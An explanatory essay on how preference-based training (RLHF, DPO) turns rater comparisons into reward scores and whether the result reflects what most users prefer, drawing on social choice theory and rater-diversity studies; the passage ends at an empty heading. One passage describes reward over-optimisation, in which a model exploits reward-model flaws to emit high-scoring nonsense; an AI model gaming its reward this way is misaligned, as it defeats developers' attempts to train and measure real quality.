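# Can preference-based training of language models represent what most users prefer?

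## How language models are trained on human preferences

Preference-based training tunes a language model on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers do this late in the process, after training the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents. A model with only the earlier training continues text well but answers requests unreliably. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. Preference-based training pushes a model towards the answers people pick when they see several side by side.

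Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons between answers are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Two people who would give the same summary different marks out of ten may still agree on which of two summaries is better.

Training needs a single target, though, so developers usually pool comparisons from many people, called raters, into one score. The model's users vastly outnumber its raters. Whether the pooled score leads a model to the answers most users prefer depends on who the raters are, what they can see, and how developers combine their comparisons.

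### From choices to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model is the reference model, the version from before preference training.

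For each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked four to nine answers by quality. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is a quick way to collect pairwise comparisons. The dataset stores each pair as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. It does not record how much better the preferred answer was.

Forty people cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the researchers trained a reward model to do it instead. A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the new layer outputs one number for a whole text, and a larger number means a better answer.

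Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

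The logistic function σ turns a score difference of zero into a probability of one half, and a large positive difference into a probability close to one. Predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

The researchers then look for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice they minimise the loss

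$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and the average runs over the dataset $D$. The loss is small when the reward model gives high probability to the choices the raters made. It grows large when the reward model confidently predicts the opposite.

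Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers, and 60 prefer A. With $d$ for the score gap, the loss on this pair is $-0.6\ln\sigma(d) - 0.4\ln(1-\sigma(d))$. It reaches its minimum where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

The gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds. A 51–49 split would give a gap of 0.04 and a 90–10 split a gap of 2.2, while unanimity would push the gap up without limit. With only two answers, the one that more than half of the raters prefer gets the higher score. This is not guaranteed when the method scores many answers together, or when people's choices depend on something the reward model does not receive.

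### From scores to a trained model

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgements for this stage. The raters' preferences now affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

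Raising the score without limit goes wrong. The reward model is an imperfect imitation of the raters, and as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, a language model can exploit the imperfections and end up producing nonsense that scores well, a failure known as reward over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

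with $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model, and β for the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. To compute it here, take answers that the model in training produces, work out how many times likelier each one is under that model than under the reference model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. It climbs as the new model favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The penalty keeps the answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores, where those scores are most trustworthy. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves some variety, since without it a model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

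The penalty also affects how far a majority gets its way. The best possible solution to the objective has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on the answer's score. If the reference model gives A and B from the 60–40 pair equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model gives A 1.5 times as often as B, the same ratio as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so the trained model gives A in roughly 98% of the cases in which it gives either answer, although only 60% of raters prefer A. But if the reference model gave B a hundred times as often as A, the trained model would still give B more often with β at 0.1, although most raters prefer A. So even with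 a perfectly fitted reward model, a trained model can depart from the majority because the penalty is strong or because the reference model heavily favored the other answer.

Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is strong evidence that preference training improves on an untuned model. It is weaker evidence that the tuned model gives the answers most users prefer, because an answer can easily beat GPT-3's and still lose to another answer the tuned model could have given.

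Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same target but takes fewer steps. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best solution can be inverted to recover the score that would have produced a trained model, given that model and its reference model. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the score of an answer is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the common term cancels. Substituting this expression for $r$ in the loss lets the comparisons train the language model directly, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The penalty still enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. For the 60–40 pair, DPO's target is the same gap of 0.41. Practical results can differ because real training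 runs seldom reach the theoretical optimum, but DPO relies fully on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

### The assumption of one shared scale

In their account of RLHF, Rafailov and colleagues state the assumption that a single hidden reward function generates the preferences in the data. This implies that all raters share one scale of quality. When two raters choose differently, the loss treats the difference as random error.

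A 60–40 split can arise in different ways. The two answers may be nearly equal, so that any rater would pick A six times out of ten. Or 60 raters may always pick A and 40 always pick B, because they want different things from an answer. The loss and the fitted gap are the same in both cases. Only repeated judgements, or information about the raters, could distinguish them. The InstructGPT data included few repeated judgements because, to save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgement on most of the comparisons. Where Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, their training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

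Some evidence supports a shared scale. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgements they were trained on. Much of what one group prefers evidently carries over to another. However, all five groups came from the same small team, which OpenAI had selected partly for agreement with its own researchers, so the test was unlikely to find a large difference between populations.

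Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the use of reward back to control theory, where engineers optimise quantities such as the energy a physical system uses. Such a quantity has a definite best value, and nobody disputes what it measures. They argue that reducing many people's desires to a single function conflicts with these origins. They also cite economists who doubt that preferences can be measured reliably at all, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about those of others.

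The fitted score still has meaning when people really disagree. If pairs are sampled evenly, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. That ranking can differ from what majorities prefer when answers are compared two at a time. Some newer methods, including Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), do not use a single score.

### Human comparisons in 2026

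In this stage of training, developers now use comparisons made by AI models as well as by humans, and rewards that a program computes by checking an answer.

Developers have used AI models to compare outputs since at least *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmful outputs. A model used a list of written principles to choose the less harmful of two outputs, and these choices replaced human feedback on harmlessness. The practice has since widened. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document describing the values and character it wants the model to have. The company wrote that Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

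People still take part in training. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, Anthropic says it hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It says the training that follows text prediction aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution. Anthropic released the successor model in November, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section of its card.

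Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, shows the scale of the remaining reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran an automated review of about one and a half million episodes from the final phase of that model's training, across thousands of training environments. The episodes it quotes include a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube and an estimate of how likely a codebase is to compile, both of which have answers a program could check. Anthropic's descriptions of its training give no figures for how much of the signal comes from people, AI judgements or automatic checks. They also cover only one company's practice, and other companies may train their models differently.

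This limits how much of a current model's behaviour human comparisons can explain. The majority's taste has little effect on how a model learns to answer a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. When Claude ranks responses by the constitution, the ranking reflects the judgement of the people who wrote that document more than that of any sample of users. Human comparisons probably matter most where no program can check the answer and people disagree about what a good one looks like, as with tone, length, advice or contested subjects. Those are also the cases where what most users prefer is in question. A Bradley–Terry loss pools choices in the same way whether people or AI models made them.

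A trained model could differ from what most of its users prefer for several reasons. The raters may not be representative of the users. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their contractors did not represent the full range of people whom the models would affect. Raters also make errors, and there is no way to catch them when only one person has labelled a comparison. OpenAI's raters also lacked context, since they had to infer what the author of a prompt wanted and could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. Finally, training averages any remaining disagreement into one number per answer. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average was always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to a minority group's judgements when a text affects that group most.

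## What "most users prefer" can mean

When there are only two answers, "most users prefer A" naturally means that more than half of users would pick A over B. This standard, majority rule, is hard to improve on. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only way to choose between two options that treats all voters alike and both options alike, picks any option that everyone prefers, and lets extra support break a tie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains.

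But a language model can answer a prompt in far more than two ways, and with three or more answers, "most users prefer" has several meanings, which can favour different answers. The phrase also doesn't specify which users. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to train models for people who disagree, any claim about what most users prefer has to state whose preferences define success. Even people who agree on which users to count can mean at least five different things by the phrase.

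### Five meanings and one example

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the answer "most users prefer" depends on which meaning is used. Five people rank three colours, which stand for three answers to the same prompt. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

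Blue is the first choice of more than half. When people compare the colours two at a time, three of the five prefer blue to red, the same three prefer blue to green, and all five prefer red to green. The colour that more than half prefer in a pair is called the pairwise majority's choice. An answer that wins all its pairs, as blue does, is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician and philosopher who proposed the idea.

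A candidate that more than half of voters rank first is always a Condorcet winner, because those voters prefer it to every rival. But a Condorcet winner doesn't need a majority of first choices. In an example from the encyclopedia, 21 voters rank four candidates, and only six put candidate C first. C still beats the other three by 13–8, 11–10 and 14–7.

A colour's Borda score, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, is its total number of wins over all the pairs. Red gets two wins against blue and five against green, for a total of seven. Blue gets three against each rival, for a total of six. Green gets two against blue and none against red, for a total of two. Each colour takes part in ten of the fifteen individual comparisons, so red comes first with 70% of its comparisons won, followed by blue with 60% and green with 20%.

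Red leads only because green is on the list. Without green, blue beats red 3 to 2. Everybody ranks green below red, so adding it gives red five more wins. Blue gains only three, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

The fifth meaning, highest average utility, depends on how much people care, which the rankings do not show. Suppose everyone rates the colours from 0 to 10, and the two who like red best give it 10 and blue 0. If the other three give blue 10 and red 9, red has the higher average, 9.4 against 6. If they give blue 10 and red 1, blue has the higher average, 6 against 4.6. Each person's ranking is the same in both cases. The rankings rule out only green, since everyone prefers red to it.

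| Meaning | What one must know about people | Result in the colour example |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of more than half | Each person's favourite among all the answers | Blue |
| Pairwise majority | Which of two given answers each person prefers | Blue over red, blue over green, red over green |
| Condorcet winner | Which way the majority goes in every pair that includes the candidate | Blue |
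| Highest Borda score | The size of the majority in every pair, and how often each pair counts | Red |
| Highest average utility | How much each person cares, on a scale common to everyone | Red or blue |

Training data meet only some of these requirements. Comparisons can be used to calculate pairwise majorities and, with enough pairs, Condorcet winners and Borda scores. They don't show a person's favourite among all possible answers or how strongly anyone feels.

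### Tests for a training method

Researchers have turned the majority meanings into tests that a training method can pass or fail. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, define three of them:

- Majority consistency: whenever more than half of the people rank the same answer first, the method ranks it first too.
- Condorcet consistency: whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the method ranks it first.
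- Pairwise majority consistency: whenever the majority's choices on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, the method's scores reproduce that ranking. If $w(A \succ B)$ is the share of people who prefer A to B, then $r(A) > r(B)$ for every pair with $w(A \succ B) > 1/2$.

In the colour example, the majority's choices fit the ranking blue, red, green. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the fifteen comparisons would score red highest, so it would fail all three tests.

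A method that passes the Condorcet test also passes the majority test. Pairwise majority consistency covers every pair of answers, not only the top answer, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an extension of Condorcet consistency to whole rankings. But it places no constraint on a method when the majority preferences form a cycle, and Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a method can then pass it and still fail the Condorcet test. Suppose three people all rank D first, and rank the rest A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single ranking fits these preferences, so the pairwise test doesn't constrain where any answer is placed, even D. Requiring scores to respect unanimous preferences would keep D first here, but would not if D had only majority support, so it makes sense to apply the Condorcet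 test as well.

The researchers also disagree about whether to count failures that the reward model cannot avoid. A reward model cannot express every ranking. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the score is proportional to that feature. The answer with value 0 or 2 can rank first, but the middle one cannot. If the majority likes the middle answer best, Ge and colleagues do not count the failure against the method, because their test applies only to rankings that the reward model can produce. Nasipuri and colleagues instead calculate the smallest corrections to individual scores that would satisfy the majority. Their approach is closer to what users experience, since a user who wanted the middle answer doesn't get it, whether or not the failure was avoidable.

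Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that a reward model can pass such tests while the trained model fails them, and that the penalty for moving away from the reference model can be enough to cause this.

### Where the comparison with elections strains

These tests come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In its standard setting, a fixed set of voters ranks a short, fixed list of candidates, and one candidate wins. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare this setting with preference-based training and find differences at every step. In preference-based training, the number of possible answers is unlimited, each rater judges only a few pairs, and the raters may not represent the population. The result is a function that must score texts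 nobody has judged, including answers to new prompts.

The endless number of possible answers is mainly a problem for the idea of a first choice. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine a group choosing a restaurant, in which 52% prefer the Chinese one to the Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly, each floor is the first choice of 26%, and the Indian restaurant leads with 48%. Language models constantly produce similar near-copies by paraphrasing the same answer, so more than half of users will seldom share a first choice. Pairwise majorities are less affected, since either floor still beats the Indian restaurant 52 to 48. But even a Condorcet winner has only beaten the other answers on the list, and the model may later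 produce a better one.

It is hard to tell what the majority prefers when few people judge each comparison. If one randomly chosen person from the colour example compares blue with red, there is a 40% chance that the record will show red as the better answer. When most comparisons have a single judge, as at OpenAI, developers can infer the majority's view only by pooling many similar cases.

Nobody has voted on the answers to new prompts. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model has to generalize from judged answers to unseen ones, from the collected prompts to new ones, and from the raters to the wider population. So for most of what a deployed model writes, "the majority prefers this" is a prediction about how people would vote.

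Dai and Fleisig conclude that majority consistency does not translate clearly to reward models, since choosing a single winner is no longer the main aim. They do offer a version of Condorcet consistency, which requires a higher score for A than for B whenever people's strength of preference, averaged over the population, favours A by more than some margin. This tests average utility, although they intend it to capture majority preference. When the three people who like blue best like red almost as much, the average favours red, even though three out of five would pick blue. Ge and colleagues and Nasipuri and colleagues count people rather than average their strength of preference, and they do so over a finite set of answers. That keeps the ordinary meaning of "most" but tests nothing outside the set.

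Users also meet the same model on many prompts, and following the majority each time can still leave most people dissatisfied, a result known as Anscombe's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with five people and three yes-or-no issues. Two people hold the winning view on all three issues. Each of the other three agrees with them on only one issue, a different one each time. This gives the winning view a 3–2 majority on every issue, but those three people lose on two issues out of three. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that a majority can even be happier if every decision were reversed, as these three people would be. A model could therefore give the majority's answer to each prompt and still lose a vote against a rival model.

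The result can also depend on which question people vote on. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, everyone agrees that a model should give an output only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks a certain output is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Two of the three find the output safe and two find it helpful, but two oppose giving it. The model would therefore be trained to give the output if people voted on each criterion separately, but not if they voted on the output itself.

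### The case for majority agreement

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when most people prefer blue, the model should return blue. They regard a Condorcet winner as a consensus choice that best reflects the population's interests. Such a winner is also stable, because no majority would prefer to switch to another answer on the list.

Ge and colleagues argue that treating disagreement as error makes sense only if there is a common truth to estimate. People can also differ legitimately because they hold different values, and then, they argue, it is better to judge a method by whether it follows principles of consensus and fairness.

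Conitzer and colleagues argue that a principled way of combining feedback would make a system fairer, because it takes more people into account. They say it would also give more accurate feedback on questions of truth, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important, and would win broader acceptance. These are reasons to choose the aggregation method openly, but they don't favor majority rule in particular. The paper also discusses methods that pick several answers or choose at random.

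Some voting theorists think the majority should not decide even in cases like the colour example, where nobody ranks red last but two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority, though critics say this rewards blandness.

The mathematician Donald Saari has a more technical argument, based on an election that Condorcet described. Of 81 voters, 41 prefer A to B, and A also beats C, but B has the higher Borda score. Saari sets aside 33 voters who form balanced groups, in which each candidate comes first, second and last equally often. He argues that their opinions cancel out. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 rank B first and 20 rank A first.

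The encyclopedia treats the dispute as unsettled, but the majority criteria are better suited to the narrower question of what most users prefer. Regardless of what cancels out, 41 of the 81 would still choose A over B. Similarly, three of the five would choose blue over red, even though red may be the better compromise.

The choice may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Michael Regenwetter and colleagues analysed data from various elections and found that voting methods reputed to be irreconcilable often agreed perfectly. But elections have few candidates, and no candidate is a paraphrase of another, so this is only weak evidence about language models.

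### The case against

The most common objection concerns minorities. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns of a "Tyranny of the Majority", in which the preferences of dominant groups systematically suppress minority perspectives. A model that always answers blue gives two people in five their last choice. A minority with stable tastes would lose on every similar prompt, whereas a losing side in politics can hope to win the next vote. Conitzer and colleagues add that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out relevant considerations.

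*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three alternatives from the literature. A model can present the range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), let users steer it towards a perspective (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people in the population hold it (distributional pluralism). Distributional pluralism can satisfy fewer users than always giving the most common answer. If 60% of users prefer blue and 40% prefer red, a model that answers in those proportions, regardless of who is asking, gives a random user their preferred answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always answering blue would satisfy 60%. Steering could in principle satisfy everyone, if the model can identify what each user wants.

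Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate models for different groups. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that AI systems with different goals might come into conflict.

Another objection is that the majority should not decide some matters. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, bases this on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no method of collective choice that works for every possible set of preferences can both respect unanimity and give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

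In Sen's example, there is a single copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let a libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each decides only whether to read it themselves, the libertine reads it, even though both would have preferred the prude to read it.

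Mishra infers that RLHF cannot align one model with everyone, and recommends aligning models with the preferences of particular groups. This inference goes further than Sen's theorem, which concerns a single outcome that binds everyone, whereas a language model can give different people different answers. Mishra's argument is strongest for behaviour that users cannot change, such as a fixed refusal or a default tone.

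Questions of fact need a different standard, because a popular answer can be false. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a large majority vote is likely to be right if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five people is right about 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people about 98%. If a common misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 40%, the vote of 101 people is right only about 2% of the time, so adding raters makes the result worse. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether everyone's feedback for AI should count equally, as votes do in a democracy, because some evaluators have more experience and some are influenced by others.

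*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, goes furthest by proposing a "non-negotiable objective floor" that takes priority over preferences. It acknowledges that this would rule out a vast array of people's actual preferences. On that view, a model that gave most users what they prefer could still be badly trained.

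## Whose judgements are collected, and how trained models compare with the public

Developers train a model on the judgements of raters and then release it to users. Opinion surveys, the usual way to measure what a majority thinks, sample the public, a third group that includes people who never use a language model. A view held by most people in one of these groups can be a minority view in another.

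Suppose people fall into two groups. In the first, 80% prefer answer A to answer B, and in the second only 30% do. The first group makes up 80% of raters but only 30% of users. As a result, 70% of raters prefer A (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), but only 45% of users do (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3). A reward model fitted to the raters' choices scores A about 0.85 higher than B (ln(0.7/0.3)), although most users prefer B.

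Buying more labels from the same kind of raters doesn't correct for differences between those raters and users. With 100 independent judgements, the standard error of the measured share is about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.5, but both samples estimate the share among raters, which is 70%.

With two groups, the gap between raters and users has a simple form:

$$\text{gap} = (q - u)(p_1 - p_2),$$

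where $q$ is the first group's share of the raters, $u$ is its share of the users, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two groups that prefer A. Here the gap is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points. It is zero if the raters have the same make-up as the users, and also if both groups like A equally often. An unrepresentative team of raters therefore does no harm on questions where the groups agree.

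A developer who records each rater's group can correct the gap afterwards by giving more weight to under-represented groups. This works only if every group that matters has some raters and they resemble the users in that group. Older datasets rarely allow this correction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people and does not identify who made each one.

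### How much preferences differ between people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their background and values in a survey, then talked to 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for two conversations on any topic, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. They collected 8,011 conversations and linked every rating to the rater's profile.

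The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Some could come from differences in topic, because participants wrote their own prompts. But when people from different backgrounds asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, they still preferred different answers.

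Kirk and colleagues also simulated the effect of using unrepresentative raters. They drew groups of participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. In the US sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants made better choices than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse choices for non-white participants.

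No model was most people's first choice. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared beside up to three others. One of the models could still have been a Condorcet winner, meaning that it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote.

PRISM probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers steered most conversations towards values or controversial topics. It may also understate worldwide disagreement, because the sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

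A larger study suggests that preferences differ mainly by age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected conversations with 28 models from 23,404 people in 22 demographic groups in the US and the UK. A model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. Young raters could therefore mislead a developer whose users are older, even if the raters are balanced on gender and ethnicity.

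People also differ in what they say they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by "truthful". Some wanted expert consensus, some all sides of an argument, and some unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Guardrails, the limits on what a model will discuss or do, came up in 11% of responses, of which 65% asked for them and 23% opposed them.

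These percentages don't measure what most people prefer, because the responses averaged 40 words and someone who didn't mention politeness may still want a polite model. Two people coding the same responses agreed only moderately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture what people mean by truthfulness. That is plausible, but nobody asked the participants to choose between answers based on the different definitions, and most might have picked the same one.

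People who disagree about which answer is best can still be satisfied with the same answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether answers were acceptable. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, a majority of the three accepted at least two answers. The researchers interpret this as evidence that several cultural outlooks are valid at once, and some of the participants' written reasons support that interpretation. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if those acceptances had been distributed at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test, so the 79% figure mainly shows that people are often content with more than one answer.

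### Answers that raters never see

Even perfectly representative raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers selected two answers that expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and a third that was balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

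People's choices varied widely within every country, with the average near "balanced". The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular reasoning and individual self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as far in that direction as the least extreme models.

The 41% figure suggests that the models lean to one side of the typical person on these two value scales, but it does not measure how many people would reject the models' answers. The analysis also left out every case in which a participant picked Llama's default answer, which removes some of the best evidence that people liked what a model produced.

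This lean carries over into training data, because developers usually sample several answers from a model for raters to compare. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security before self-expression. A religious rater who wants a religious answer then has to choose between secular ones, and the data record a preference for whichever the rater disliked less.

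Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy in asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. To test whether it improved training, they had an AI judge pick the answers closest to a given set of values and trained models on its choices. Models trained on ordinarily sampled answers expressed those values better than the original models only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. Models trained on the more varied answers did so about 70–90% of the time.

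The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of comparisons from five countries. They compare it with HH and PRISM as follows:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
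| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Raters in samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |

The prompts with ten or more raters are especially useful here, because they let researchers count a majority on one particular set of answers.

### Changing the raters and measuring the model

Differences between raters matter only if they carry over into the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

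The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal amounts of data from different groups, repeating the experiment on seven base models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results. The raters' identity had a modest effect on the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on it than those trained on Black participants'.

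How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untuned model, and averaging the ratings of each answer cut it by 22.9. Taking a majority vote cut it by 15.8 points, and using only unanimous ratings cut it by 3.9. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since raters disagreed on 85% of answers, leaving few unanimous ratings to train on. But averaging leaves one rating per answer, just as majority voting does, and it still reduced toxicity much more. An average keeps some information about how strongly people felt, which a majority vote discards.

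Ali and colleagues used an AI model to score the trained models for toxicity and emotional awareness, and did not ask people which trained model they preferred. The least toxic model may not be the one most people would choose, so these results are not evidence that majority voting serves the majority badly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mix of opinions more tightly. They used survey questions to which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three open models to imitate the answers in these sets. They trained some versions further with DPO, with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, or with both.

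On reworded versions of questions covered in training, the models amplified the imbalance. When a model was trained on a 70–30 mix, its answers typically matched the larger group's view on more than 70% of the questions where they matched either group's. The effect was weaker when the last training stage was GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Amplifying the majority's preference is unfair to the smaller group, but it is consistent with majority rule, under which the larger side should always win. It becomes a problem when most users disagree with most raters, because training amplifies the majority view in the raters' examples. If raters favour one kind of answer 60–40 and most users prefer the other, the trained model can favour the raters' choice by an even wider margin.

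A model's political lean before preference training also affects the result. When Liu and colleagues gave DPO a balanced set of examples, a model that already favoured one party stayed close to its original position. Moving a strongly partisan model to the middle took a clear majority of examples from the other side. A developer could therefore hire a perfectly representative team of raters and still release a model with a lean that the raters don't share.

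### Comparing models with public opinion

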